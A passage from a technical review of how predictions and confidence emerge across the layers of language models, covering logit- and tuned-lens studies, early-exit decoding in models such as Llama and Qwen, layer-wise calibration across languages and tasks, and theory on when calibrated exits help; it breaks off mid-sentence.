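The layer at which the final prediction first appears depends on the kind of token. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which both have 32 layers, determiners such as "the" first became the top prediction around layer 5 on average, and nouns, verbs and adjectives closer to layer 20. At layer 10, the prediction was almost twice as likely to match the final one when the final token was a function word or punctuation mark as when it was a content word.

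Gupta and colleagues grouped the positions by their final token, which is not available at an early layer, so this result does not show that a system could stop early on easy words. Suppose "the" is the final token at 5 of 100 positions. A readout that always returns "the" would match all five at layer 1, making "the" look like a very easy word, but it would be wrong at the other 95. A system deciding whether to stop at layer 1 has only the readout's top token, so the relevant figure is the overturn rate.

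Factual answers are less open to this objection because their tokens are rarely common words. Gupta and colleagues asked the models factual questions and kept the correct answers. For three-token answers in Pythia-6.9B, the first token became the top prediction around layer 27 on average, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. Later tokens can be easier to predict because of the text before them, as "City" is after "New York". Single-token answers became the top prediction around layer 15, which suggests that the first token of a longer answer needs the most computation. When the answers were wrong, however, the first token of a longer answer took no more layers than a one-token answer.

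On multiple-choice questions, the valid options reach the top of the ranking in roughly the first half of the network, and the model uses much of the rest to choose between them. On MMLU, a large set of four-option exam questions, Pythia-6.9B's top option kept switching between layers, with some bias towards A in the middle layers. On a sentiment task, "positive" led on average until the last layer, whatever the review.

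Gupta and colleagues confirmed the two phases without using a lens. They copied the state from a sentiment question into the same layer of the model while it processed an MMLU question. When they copied it at an early layer, the model still answered with a letter from A to D. When they copied it at a layer after the transition, the model answered "positive" or "negative". The tuned lens predicted the layer of this change well in three of the four models but failed in Llama3-8B, where "neutral", which was not an option, stayed among the top tokens. A system that stopped between the two phases would produce answers that are in the right format but depend little on the question.

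### The parts of a sum

A model can work out much of the answer to an arithmetic problem before it ranks that answer first. In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) trained probes on all 32 layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Probes are small linear classifiers that detect one property from a layer's state. These read the state at the last token of a prompt such as "Calculate: 45 + 23 = ".

The layout of the sum became readable first. By layer 14, probes trained on two-digit numbers could tell $a+b$, $b+a$ and $a+a$ apart in four-digit sums with nearly 100 percent accuracy. Accuracy on carries started to rise at about that depth and was close to 100 percent by layer 19. Probes could barely read the total up to layer 8, but their accuracy improved sharply around layer 16 and was also close to 100 percent from layer 19. Accuracy on the individual digits of the result levelled off only after layer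 28. In a test of 1,000 three-digit problems with the logit lens, the correct total first became the top prediction between layers 23 and 31, most often at layer 30.

The total seems to be present at layer 19 but reaches the top of the ranking up to twelve layers later. The comparison exaggerates the delay, because the probe only had to distinguish ten neighbouring totals, such as 500 to 509, while the unembedding has to rank the right number above the whole vocabulary. Part of the delay also arises because the raw unembedding often decodes intermediate states inaccurately. Yan writes in the published abstract that the four stages help explain why the logit lens is informative mainly in later layers.

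The order of the last stages is less certain than the rest. A probe that can tell 503 from 507 has in effect identified the last digit, so it is odd that the digits become readable nine layers after the total. This may be because Yan used 400 examples for each total but only 1,000 problems altogether for the digits. Yan also acknowledges that a probe can show that a state contains some information, but not that later layers use it.

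*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) also reports that predictions approach the answer gradually. In the model it examines, the 33rd layer favours even numbers and the 45th performs addition modulo 10, which determines the last digit. An early prediction can therefore have the right parity but still be the wrong number.

### Llama 2 with a perfect exit rule

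Shan, Meng and colleagues (2024) give the most optimistic estimate of how much computation a frozen model could save, in *Early Exit Is a Natural Capability in Transformer-based Models*. They applied the model's own unembedding to each layer of the chat versions of Llama 2, with no extra training, and recorded the first layer whose prediction matched the final one. Every token passed through the full model, so early errors could not affect later text. On translation, the first match came on average at layer 23.5 of 32 in the 7-billion-parameter model and layer 25.5 of 40 in the 13-billion-parameter model. A perfect exit rule could therefore skip up to about a quarter of the layers in the smaller model and a third in the larger.

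They also report that 88 percent of the smaller model's translation tokens, and 97 percent of its tokens on a question-answering task, matched the final prediction before the last layer. These percentages are less impressive than they sound, because a token that matches one layer before the end counts as much as one that matches at layer 5. The larger model's share was only 64 percent on summarisation, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that no more than 11 percent of tokens need the last layer.

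Shan and colleagues tested practical rules that exited when the top probability was high enough, when the distribution was concentrated enough, or when several layers in a row gave the same top token. In Llama 2, these rules gave a slight speed-up without early-exit training. But the layers they chose were far from the first layer whose top token matched the final prediction, even after the researchers trained the model for early exit.

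Shan and colleagues also found the opposite order of word types from Gupta and colleagues. In German-to-English translation, nouns first matched the final prediction at layer 19.8 on average and adjectives at 19.4, but determiners at 25.7 and punctuation at 26.8. The two studies used different tasks and models, but the choice of lens alone could produce the reversal. The logit lens gives common tokens too little probability at early layers, so "the" appears late. The tuned lens gives them their usual probability, so "the" appears first by default. Neither order shows which words are easy for the model to predict. Under both lenses, the first piece of a word, like the first token of a fact, appears later than the pieces that complete it.

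### Less room in newer models

Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, argue that whatever room for early exit Llama 2 had is shrinking. Their main measure is the cosine similarity between the scores $z_\ell$ that the unembedding gives at layer $\ell$ and the final scores $z_L$:

$$S_\ell = \frac{z_\ell \cdot z_L}{\|z_\ell\|\,\|z_L\|}.$$

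It equals 1 when the two lists of scores are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated. The paper also makes similar comparisons of hidden states and of the sets of top ten tokens.

The oracle test uses this similarity as an exit rule. At each step, the full model runs and the unembedding turns every layer's state into scores. The rule picks the first layer whose similarity to the final scores reaches a threshold and adds that layer's top token to the text. The test is called an oracle because choosing the exit layer requires the final scores. On MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, Wei and colleagues searched for the threshold that let each model skip the most layers while lowering accuracy by at most about 5 percentage points.

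| Model | MMLU accuracy, full → early | Layers skipped | GSM8K accuracy, full → early | Layers skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 0.41 → 0.38 | 4.69% | 0.21 → 0.17 | 2.13% |
| Llama3-8B | 0.54 → 0.52 | 0.18% | 0.37 → 0.33 | 0.04% |
| Llama4-Scout | 0.76 → 0.73 | 0.32% | 0.85 → 0.82 | 0.18% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.24 → 0.24 | 0% | 0.53 → 0.53 | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.41 → 0.39 | 0.10% | 0.54 → 0.51 | 0.62% |
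| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.74 → 0.69 | 7.26% | 0.61 → 0.57 | 4.48% |

Even the better figures are small. In Llama2-7B, 4.69 percent means skipping one and a half layers per token. In Llama3-8B, 0.18 percent means skipping one layer about every 17 tokens, and the model answers two fewer questions in a hundred correctly.

Wei and colleagues call the test an upper bound on what conventional early exit can achieve, but Shan and colleagues' results contradict this. On GSM8K, the first match in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model came at layer 20.6 on average, so exiting there would skip about a third of the layers without changing the output. The similarity rule skipped 2 percent of the layers in nearly the same model and lost accuracy. Both rules use the final output, so the gap must come mostly from their different criteria.

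In the mileage example from earlier, the two criteria give different results. The final scores for "15", "75" and "5" were 2, 1 and 0, and the halfway scores were 1.0, 1.2 and 0. Their cosine similarity is 0.92, even though the halfway layer ranks "75" first instead of "15". Early scores of 1, −1 and −1 would rank the right token first but have a similarity of only 0.26. Adding 10 to every score at both layers doesn't change the probabilities, but it raises the similarity of the halfway scores to the final ones from 0.92 to 0.999. This could be why GPT-OSS-20B shows high similarity at all depths while its top ten tokens keep changing. Wei and colleagues interpret this pattern as a sign that the model's probabilities are right early on.

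The table therefore shows how models compare under one rule, not how much computation a perfect rule would save. Llama 3 and Llama 4 do far worse than Llama 2 under that rule. GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI released in 2025, is a large exception to the claimed decline.

### Size, architecture and training

For broader comparisons, Wei and colleagues combine similarity and savings into an early-exit adaptability score. They rescale $S_\ell$ to lie between 0 and 1, combine it with the share of layers that an exit at $\ell$ would skip, and average over all layers before the last:

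$$\mathrm{EAS} = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L-1} \tilde{S}_\ell^{\,\alpha}\left(\frac{L-\ell}{L}\right)^{1-\alpha}.$$

The score has a narrow useful range. With equal weights ($\alpha = 0.5$) and the obvious rescaling, $(S_\ell+1)/2$, a 32-layer model whose early scores were unrelated to its final ones would get 0.47, while one with perfect similarity at every layer would get only 0.67.

The published scores range from 0.35 to 0.59 and do not decline steadily. They fall from 0.52 for Llama2-7B to 0.46 for Llama3-8B, but in Alibaba's Qwen family they rise from 0.36 for Qwen2-7B to 0.41 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.51 for Qwen3-8B. The scores also do not match the oracle test closely, since Qwen3-8B scores almost the same as Llama2-7B but could skip only a fiftieth as many layers on MMLU.

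Wei and colleagues report that larger models mostly score higher than smaller ones of the same family, and they see the most promise in models above 20 billion parameters. They also conclude that mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their feed-forward blocks, suit early exit less well than dense models. That conclusion rests on one comparison, between Qwen3-8B and the mixture model Qwen3-30B-A3B, and GPT-OSS-20B, which has the highest score of all, is also a mixture-of-experts model. State space models, which carry a running summary of the text instead of using attention, did worst in the direct comparison, but it included only one such model.

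The evidence on training is also thin, but it suggests that the final prediction appears later in the network after more training. Across saved checkpoints of Pythia-12B, the middle layers grow less similar to the output as pretraining continues. In Qwen3-4B, the layers come to resemble the final output later in the instruction-tuned version than in the base version. If this holds generally, the chat models people use offer less room for early exit than the base models that many studies examine.

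Wei and colleagues used 100 prompts per dataset, so the permitted loss of accuracy is five questions, and they describe no separate set of prompts for choosing the threshold. Both limit all these results. Qwen2-7B's accuracy on MMLU is 0.24, no better than guessing among four options, so its result of zero skipped layers there means little.

The other limitation is that the oracle test decodes intermediate layers with the raw unembedding, which did far worse than a fitted map in Kaplan's experiment on a small Qwen2.5 model. A Qwen model that skips no layers in the test could still hold usable predictions that the unembedding fails to decode. Wei and colleagues restrict their claims to methods with little or no extra training and note that added prediction heads can do better. Their results are a good guide to how early exit performs in an unmodified model, but they don't reliably show how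 early the model's answer is available.

### Whether the later layers do new work

Late matches could mean that the upper layers compute something new, or that they only polish an answer that is already there. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested this by removing layers, mostly in Llama 3.1 70B on ten GSM8K problems. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the contribution $u_k$ of each later layer changed, relative to its original size:

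$$\frac{\|u_k - \bar{u}_k\|}{\|u_k\|},$$

where $\bar{u}_k$ is the contribution after the skip. Skipping a layer in the first half changed later contributions a great deal. Skipping one in the second half changed them little, yet it affected the model's output about as much. When they skipped layers only at earlier positions in the text, the second half had almost no effect on later tokens, apart from a few layers at the very top.

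The upper layers therefore seem to work on the current token largely independently of one another. Starting near the middle of the network, the logit lens's distribution also moves steadily closer to the final one. Csordás and colleagues call this refinement and consider it wasteful to spend half of a model on it. But refinement can still determine which token the model predicts. In the multiple-choice questions, models choose between the options mainly in their later layers, so the upper layers aren't necessarily safe to drop just because they build little on each other.

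If difficult problems needed more layers, a system could save computation on easy ones. Csordás and colleagues tested whether they do, using mathematics problems of graded difficulty and questions that require several factual steps, with 20 examples at each level. The depth at which layers mattered did not increase with difficulty. Gupta and colleagues claim that easier tasks use fewer layers, but they recorded when a given token first leads the ranking, whereas Csordás and colleagues recorded which layers influence later computation. A model could do the same amount of processing for every token and still rank "City" first at an early layer after "New York".

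*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) reports limited evidence that pretrained models use more layers for harder questions. The models answered questions about family stories, which required combining a known number of relationships. Some of the larger pretrained models reached plausible answers in fewer layers on the easier questions, and models generally took more layers to combine information as the chain of relationships grew. The effect was clearer after fine-tuning on the task, and strongest when the fine-tuning did not preserve general language ability.

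Greater depth does not seem to add new kinds of computation. Csordás and colleagues fitted linear maps from each layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to each layer of the 14B version, and layers at the same relative depth matched best. The larger model seems to stretch similar processing over more layers, so it does not necessarily reach its answer at an earlier fraction of its depth. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* finds that loss falls in inverse proportion to depth, and suggests that many similar layers reduce error by averaging, as one does with repeated measurements. If so, each later layer removes a little of the remaining error, and the prediction has no natural finishing point.

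How developers usually train these models may also explain why the second half is weak. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* reports that models use their depth more effectively when new layers are gradually inserted in the middle during training. If developers adopt such methods for their efficiency and better reasoning, the upper layers will probably matter more, and even fewer layers could be skipped in an unmodified model.

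## How well confidence matches accuracy at each layer

A layer can rank the right answer first and still give it a misleading probability. An exit rule relies on that probability, so Joshi and colleagues tracked accuracy and calibration separately through the layers of Microsoft's small model Phi-2, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. Their main test was MMLU, with about 14,000 four-option questions and no solved examples in the prompt. After every layer, they applied the logit lens at the position just before the answer letter. They took the most probable option letter as the layer's prediction and that letter's probability as its confidence.

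### Overconfidence after the answer has settled

In Phi-2, accuracy stays near the 25 percent expected from guessing until layer 22, then climbs and settles by about layer 26. The ECE gets worse from about layer 25 to layer 28 and improves only in the last few layers. The maximum calibration error, the gap in the worst bin, follows the same pattern. Joshi and colleagues call the final stretch a "confidence correction phase" and found one in all four models.

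| Model | Accuracy starts to rise | Accuracy settles | ECE worsens | ECE improves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | layer 22 | layer 25–26 | layers 25–28 | layers 28–31 |
| Llama-3-8B | layer 15 | layer 17 | layers 25–28 | layers 28–31 |
| Mistral-7B | layer 16–17 | layer 24 | layers 24–28 | layers 28–31 |
| Llama-2-7B | layer 24 | layer 27 | layers 25–27 | layers 28–31 |

Each model's layers run from 0 to 31. The expected calibration error (ECE) starts to fall at about layer 28 in all of them, even though accuracy settles at layer 17 in Llama-3-8B and layer 27 in Llama-2-7B. The improvement therefore seems to depend much more on how close a layer is to the output than on when accuracy settles.

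A low ECE at the early layers doesn't show that their predictions are reliable, because a layer that guesses with 25 percent confidence is also well calibrated. The risky layers for early exit are the ones just after accuracy levels off. At layer 28 of Phi-2, a system would get nearly the full model's accuracy, but its confidence scores would be too high, so a confidence threshold that works at the last layer would accept too many wrong answers.

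The pattern is much less clear outside MMLU. Joshi and colleagues also tested four two-option tasks, on grammar, cause and effect, film reviews and common misconceptions. Phi-2's accuracy on these rises gradually until about layer 28, so a change in ECE could come from better answers as easily as from better confidence estimates. On TruthfulQA, the misconceptions task, its confidence was often too low, so the overconfidence found shortly before the end of the network on MMLU's English knowledge questions does not extend to every task.

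### How late layers could change confidence but keep the answer

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gave an earlier account of how late layers control confidence. According to Joshi and colleagues, it identified "entropy neurons" in the final layers, which change how spread out the output distribution is but hardly change which token ranks first. They do this by writing to the null space of the unembedding matrix, the set of directions that the matrix maps to zero.

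A vector in the null space of the unembedding adds nothing to any token's score, so it can affect the output only through the normalisation applied before the unembedding. Suppose the state has three numbers and there are two tokens. Token A's score is three times the first number and token B's is three times the second, so the unembedding ignores the third. The normalisation divides the state by its root mean square. A state of (3, 1, 0) has a root mean square of 1.83, which puts A ahead of B by 6/1.83 = 3.29 and gives A a probability of 96 percent. If a neuron adds 4 to the third number, the root mean square rises to 2.94, A's lead shrinks to 2.04 and its probability falls to 88 percent. A late layer can correct overconfidence in this way without changing which token is ranked first.

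Joshi and colleagues tested the role of these directions by removing the components of the unembedding matrix with the smallest 5, 10 or 15 percent of singular values. In Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B, the singular values drop sharply in the last 5 percent, so those directions are close to a null space. The removal barely changed Phi-2's accuracy, while its calibration improved at some layers and worsened at others. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the null space plays a supporting role.

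The test provides little evidence about entropy neurons, though, because removing the smallest components only zeroes the unembedding's weights along directions where they were already close to zero. In the example above, the third number would still enlarge the state, the normalisation would still shrink the other two, and A's probability would still fall to 88 percent. Removing the effect would require deleting those directions from the state before the normalisation.

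The second experiment looked for a single direction that controls confidence. With $A_i$ for Phi-2's residual stream after layer $i$, Joshi and colleagues took the change made by each of the last three layers, scaled it to length one, and averaged:

$$\hat{c} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=29}^{31} \frac{A_i - A_{i-1}}{\|A_i - A_{i-1}\|}.$$

They then added a small multiple of $\hat{c}$ to the residual stream in the upper layers, which lowered both calibration errors without reducing accuracy. A direction computed on the humanities questions also improved calibration on the other MMLU subjects and on TruthfulQA. This direction did not lie mainly in the null space.

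Two more mundane effects could also produce this result. First, the direction is an average of what the last layers add, so adding it to an earlier state supplies part of what the logit lens leaves out, much as the constant in a tuned lens does. Second, almost any added vector makes the state larger, which lowers confidence through the normalisation. Joshi and colleagues describe no comparison with random vectors of the same size, so it is hard to say how much the particular direction matters. When they extracted directions in the same way from Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, the effect on calibration was inconsistent. The correction phase appears in all four models, but the evidence that a direction underlies it comes only from Phi-2.

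### Languages other than English

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, report what looks like the reverse. They tested eight model families on MMMLU, a version of MMLU in English and 14 other languages, and on Belebele, a reading test in 122 language variants. For most languages other than English, calibration was best a few layers before the end and got worse towards the output, while for English it improved all the way to the last layer.

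The last layer of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chat model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.046 on English questions and an average of 0.231 on the other 14 languages. It was mostly underconfident in those languages, with an average confidence of 35 percent and an accuracy of 41 percent. Aya, a model built for many languages, was overconfident in all 15 languages, including English.

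The fivefold gap is probably too large, because some of the published MMMLU values cannot be the standard ECE, which gives larger bins more weight. Zhou and colleagues also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). The standard ECE cannot exceed the square root of the Brier score, because the gap between average confidence and accuracy in a bin is at most the average distance between confidence and outcome, and an average distance is at most the root mean square distance. Mistral answered 0.1 percent of the Bengali questions correctly, with a Brier score of 0.117, so its ECE could be at most 0.34, but the published figure is 0.50. The published figures may instead be plain averages over ten bins, which count small bins as much as large ones and would give about 0.50 when nearly every answer is wrong.

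Results are also better in English on the measures that don't use bins, but the gap is smaller. Llama 3's Brier score (lower is better) was 0.176 in English and 0.230 in other languages, and its AUROC (higher is better) was 0.80 in English and 0.64 in the others.

Part of the low confidence also concerns the form of the answer. If the probabilities of the four letters summed to one, the highest could never be below 25 percent. Llama 3's average confidence was 24.0 percent in Japanese and 23.2 percent in Chinese, so some of the probability must have gone to tokens other than the four letters. A model could be fairly sure that the answer is C and unsure whether to begin with "C" or with a word. When Zhou and colleagues scored the full text of each option and made the four probabilities sum to one, the ECE gap between English and the other languages was 0.069, compared with 0.185 for the letters.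 (This check used a smaller set of questions, and accuracy was lower too.)

### Confidence in the last layer's answer

The two studies attach different confidences to different answers. Joshi and colleagues score each layer's own prediction. Zhou and colleagues always keep the last layer's answer and ask what probability an earlier layer gives to it:

$$\mathrm{Conf}_\ell(x) = p_\ell(\hat{y}_L), \qquad \hat{y}_L = \text{the last layer's top token}.$$

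Suppose a layer halfway up gives A a probability of 0.4 and C a probability of 0.2, and the full model correctly answers C. Joshi and colleagues would record A as a wrong prediction with confidence 0.4, while Zhou and colleagues would record C as a right one with confidence 0.2.

The choice of measure changes the shape of the ECE curve across layers. On Joshi and colleagues' measure, the early layers have low confidence and low accuracy, so their ECE can be small. The other measure uses the full model's accuracy at every layer, which is 61 percent for Llama 3 in English. The early layers give the final answer little probability, so the ECE starts high and falls as that probability grows.

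The difference matters less near the top of the network, because a layer's own answer there is usually the final one. In those layers, language explains most of the apparent conflict. Joshi and colleagues used English questions, and both studies find that the last few layers improve calibration in English. The remaining mismatch is that Joshi and colleagues see the English ECE of Llama-3-8B get worse between layers 25 and 28, while Zhou and colleagues see a steady improvement in a closely related model. This could be because Zhou and colleagues used a chat model or because they put eight solved examples in each prompt.

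The measures also have different uses. Zhou and colleagues look up the last layer's answer in the probabilities at layer 29, which requires running the full model. Their method therefore saves no computation, but it shows how far to trust the full model. Someone who wants to stop at layer 29 and output that layer's answer needs to know how well calibrated that answer is, which Zhou and colleagues did not measure.

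### What earlier layers add to the final confidence

Zhou and colleagues tried three ways of using the earlier layers, choosing layers on one set of questions and testing on another. The first takes confidence from the single layer with the lowest average ECE. The second averages the distributions of all layers that are better calibrated than the final layer. The third, LACE, selects those layers separately for each language. The table shows the results on MMMLU for two sizes of Llama 3.1, averaged over languages and before any further recalibration.

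| Source of confidence | 8B: ECE | 8B: Brier | 8B: AUROC | 70B: ECE | 70B: Brier | 70B: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.224 | 0.230 | 0.64 | 0.235 | 0.221 | 0.65 |
| Best single layer | 0.143 | 0.228 | 0.71 | 0.163 | 0.161 | 0.85 |
| Average of better layers | 0.118 | 0.202 | 0.74 | 0.139 | 0.164 | 0.79 |
| LACE | 0.060 | 0.205 | 0.73 | 0.061 | 0.158 | 0.79 |

Because the ECE is in doubt, the other columns are a better guide. The smaller model answers 43 percent of the questions correctly, so a forecaster who always stated 43 percent would get a Brier score of about 0.245. The last layer's 0.230 is only a little better. The best single layer hardly improves on it, but averaging several layers improves on it more. In the larger model, even one earlier layer makes a big difference, and its AUROC of 0.85 means that it separates right answers from wrong ones far better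 than the last layer does. Rescaling the last layer's confidence could not achieve this, because rescaling keeps the predictions in the same order.

The evidence from Aya is less convincing. Its AUROC stays near 0.68 whichever layers the confidence comes from. LACE cuts its ECE from 0.244 to 0.114, but a standard correction of the last layer's confidence, fitted once for all languages, cuts it to 0.092. Aya's main problem is overconfidence, and this correction fixes much of it without using the intermediate layers.

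The paper's lowest ECE for Llama 3 8B on MMMLU is 0.031, from LACE combined with a further correction fitted to each language. The comparable figure for the last layer is 0.202, but it used the same correction for every language, so the difference combines the benefit of earlier layers with the benefit of knowing which language a question is in. LACE also needs labelled questions in each language to choose the layers. Zhou and colleagues used 1,000, and found that 500 led to nearly the same choice.

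Zhou and colleagues extended the test to written answers with MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages. They measured confidence as the gap in probability between the two most probable tokens, averaged over the text. In Bengali, the ECE was 0.66 at the last layer and lowest at layer 23, at 0.016. This low value may mean little, because the gap tends to be small at early layers and large at late ones. At some layer its average will therefore come close to the accuracy, here 18 percent, even if the gap doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. They also chose the best layer using the same problems on which they report its ECE. In a fairer test that used separate problems to choose layers, LACE lowered the average ECE from 0.35 to 0.19, but raised it in English from 0.15 to 0.18.

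Zhou and colleagues suggest that the middle of the network represents meaning in a form that languages share, and that the last layers adapt it to mostly English output. The English results fit this explanation, as does the small gap between English and other languages in Qwen3, whose training data covered 119 languages. They did not test the explanation by changing the last layers. A shift of probability towards tokens other than the option letters would produce similar results and could be part of the same process.

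### What trained probes find in vision networks

Joshi and colleagues contrast their results with those of Wang and Zhang (2024), who studied image classifiers in *Calibration Bottleneck*. Wang and Zhang trained linear probes on the hidden layers and found that calibration error followed a U-shaped curve, lowest in the middle layers and rising towards the output. They attribute the rise to overcompression, in which the last layers discard too much information about the input.

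The networks, the data and the readouts all differ, so the contrast is weak evidence about language models in particular. The difference in readout may matter most. A probe learns from labelled examples how much confidence each layer's state justifies, whereas the logit lens reuses the unembedding matrix, which was trained to read only the last layer. Joshi and colleagues prefer the logit lens because it adds no supervision and so should better reflect the model's own confidence. But a readout that often picks the wrong token from an early state can also give the right token the wrong probability. Some of the overconfidence at layer 28 could come from the lens, and the last layers may just be converting the state into a form that the unembedding matrix can read. Measuring the ECE of a tuned lens at the same layers would help show how much of the overconfidence comes from the logit lens and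 how much from the model.

### The same confidence on different kinds of text

Kaplan used fitted readouts and found that the confidence needed for a safe exit depends heavily on the text. The main experiment attached a readout at layer 14 of the 28-layer Qwen2.5-1.5B. For each of seven kinds of request, Kaplan looked for the lowest exit threshold at which 90 percent of the accepted tokens were among the full model's likely tokens. The first three columns of figures are for this model, and the last two give the thresholds for two larger models, also read at half depth.

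| Kind of text | Acceptable with no threshold | Threshold | Tokens accepted early | Threshold, Qwen2.5-7B | Threshold, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic problems | 87% | 0.30 | 96% | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Extracting facts | 71% | 0.62 | 67% | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Customer service | 76% | 0.70 | 57% | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| English explanations | 52% | 0.89 | 22% | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| The same, with a fixed instruction | 54% | 0.91 | 19% | 0.99 | 0.97 |
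| Python code | 54% | 0.93 | 29% | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Chinese explanations | 46% | 0.98 | 8% | 0.99 | 0.99 |

An operator who doesn't know what users will ask has to apply the strictest threshold, 0.98, to everything. The share of arithmetic tokens accepted early then falls from 96 to 50 percent.

Two texts can need different thresholds even if a given confidence means the same thing in both. Suppose confidence is perfectly calibrated on two texts. The first has 80 tokens with confidence 1.0 and 20 with confidence 0.5, so 90 of the 100 are acceptable and a threshold of 0.5 is enough. The second has 20 tokens with confidence 1.0 and 80 with confidence 0.5, so only 60 are acceptable and the threshold has to rise above 0.5. The first text has more easy tokens to make up for the doubtful ones. Such differences account for part of the range of thresholds in the table. Because easy tokens raise the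 average, an arithmetic token with a confidence of just 0.30 is probably acceptable much less than 90 percent of the time.

A token with a confidence of 0.9 or more is more likely to be acceptable in arithmetic than in Chinese. In Chinese, fewer than 90 percent of such tokens are acceptable, though their average confidence is at least 0.9, so the readout is overconfident on them. In arithmetic, 90 percent of the tokens above 0.30 are acceptable, and acceptance rises with confidence, so the share above 0.9 must be at least as high.

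A second comparison, using Llama-3.1-8B, does not depend on how easy the text is. Chinese explanations needed a higher threshold than English ones on the same topics, even though the model's early tokens were acceptable slightly more often in Chinese when no threshold was applied (57 against 53 percent). Kaplan warns that no native speaker checked the Chinese prompts. The thresholds are also based on twelve held-out responses for each kind of text, so small differences between them mean little.

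These percentages count a token as acceptable if the full model gives it enough probability, even if it is wrong. When the next token is a digit, several digits may qualify, although only one is right. With early exit, the models lost many of their correct answers to arithmetic problems, even though arithmetic looks safest in the table.

Within one kind of text, confidence still ranks tokens fairly well. In a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the readout's confidence separated acceptable from unacceptable tokens with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.85. Kaplan hoped to replace confidence with a signal that needs less compute, how much the residual stream changes between neighbouring layers. The theory was that once the state stops changing, the predicted token is settled. The signal was almost useless, with rank correlations between −0.12 and +0.11.

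### Earlier layers as a check on tool calls

Comparing decoded text across layers works better than Kaplan's comparison of raw states, at least for judging a finished output. Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025), in *MICE for CATs*, applied this method to tool calls, the commands a language model uses to search a database or delete a file. They proposed that a call that forms gradually over the upper half of the network deserves more trust than one that changes abruptly in the last few layers, even if the final probabilities are the same.

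The model first writes the full tool call. The logit lens then gives the top token for every position at each earlier layer, which produces a rough version of the call for each layer. A separate language model scores how similar each version is to the final call. A small classifier uses these scores and the final layer's own probability for the call to estimate the chance that the call is correct. Subramani and colleagues trained the classifier on 1,500 labelled examples covering 50 tools, and tested it on 750 more with three small Llama 3 models. They counted a call as correct only if it exactly matched the reference.

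The final layer's probability was badly calibrated on its own, with errors of 0.18 to 0.31 on a version of ECE that uses a smooth curve instead of bins. A random forest (a classifier that averages many decision trees) trained on the layer scores had an error between 0.03 and 0.04. Recalibrating the final probability on the same training examples did about as well, with no significant differences, so using the earlier layers did not measurably improve calibration beyond that.

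They did help in deciding which calls to execute. Subramani and colleagues give a correct call a value of 1, a wrong call a negative value $f$, and no call a value of 0. With an estimated chance $\hat{p}$ of being correct, executing the call is worthwhile if

$$\hat{p} + (1-\hat{p})f > 0, \qquad \text{that is, if} \quad \hat{p} > \frac{-f}{1-f}.$$

If a wrong call loses as much as a right one gains ($f = -1$), the threshold is 0.5. If it loses nine times as much, the threshold is 0.9. The random forest earned significantly more than the recalibrated probability with all three models at the 0.5 threshold and with two of them at 0.9. When a wrong call lost only a ninth of what a right one gained, the choice of method made no significant difference, because executing nearly every call was already close to the best policy.

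It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from the layers. The final probability was the most important input, about three times as important as any other in the random forest for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Logistic regression, a simpler classifier, did about as well with that probability alone as with all the layer scores added. The random forest did need the layer scores, and those from the upper half of the network helped more than those from the lower half. For tools absent from its training data, the method did no better than the recalibrated final probability, although the recalibration used examples of every tool.

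## What calibration and statistical guarantees can do for a rule that stops early

An exit rule should stop the network when the remaining layers aren't worth running. Confidence in the current answer only partly indicates this, because a network gets some inputs wrong at every depth, and running more layers doesn't correct them.

Suppose a network has two exits, where reaching the first takes one unit of computation and continuing to the second takes one more. Of 100 inputs, both exits are right on 60, only the second is right on 20, and neither is right on 20. Running every input to the second exit gives 80 correct answers and uses 200 units. A rule that stopped exactly when the first exit was right would give the same 80 correct answers with 140 units, one for each of 60 inputs and two for each of the other 40. Also stopping early on the 20 inputs that neither exit gets right would reduce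 the total to 120 units without losing a correct answer.

If the first exit assigned a confidence of 0.6 to every input, it would be perfectly calibrated, but like the predictor that always answers "cat", it couldn't tell inputs apart. A threshold would stop either all of the inputs there, giving 60 correct answers for 100 units, or none of them.

Kubaty and colleagues argue that better-calibrated exits are not enough to make a better early-exit network, although many papers have assumed they are. They support this with a theoretical analysis and experiments on image classifiers.

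### Why calibrated exits need not improve with depth

The strictest form of calibration requires an exit to report the true probability of every class, given everything in the input. Each input has only one such set of probabilities, so if every exit met this standard, they would all make identical predictions and there would be no reason to run the layers after the first exit. In a network whose later layers are worth running, some exits must therefore fail to meet this standard.

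Calibration in the usual sense is weaker, because it only constrains averages over groups of inputs. Suppose there are 100 yes-or-no questions. The first exit splits them into two groups of 50, and the correct answer is "yes" for 90 percent of one group and 10 percent of the other. The second exit splits the same questions differently, into two groups of 50 where the rates are 60 and 40 percent. If each exit gives every question its group's rate as the probability of "yes", both exits are perfectly calibrated, but accuracy falls from 90 percent at the first exit to 60 percent at the second.

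Kubaty and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if each exit refines the grouping of the one before. A later exit may split an earlier group, but it may not mix inputs from different groups. Write $\Phi_m(x)$ for the group in which exit $m$ places input $x$, and $\Delta_m(x)$ for its excess risk, the amount by which its expected log loss exceeds that of the true probabilities. (Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class.) For a later exit $e$,

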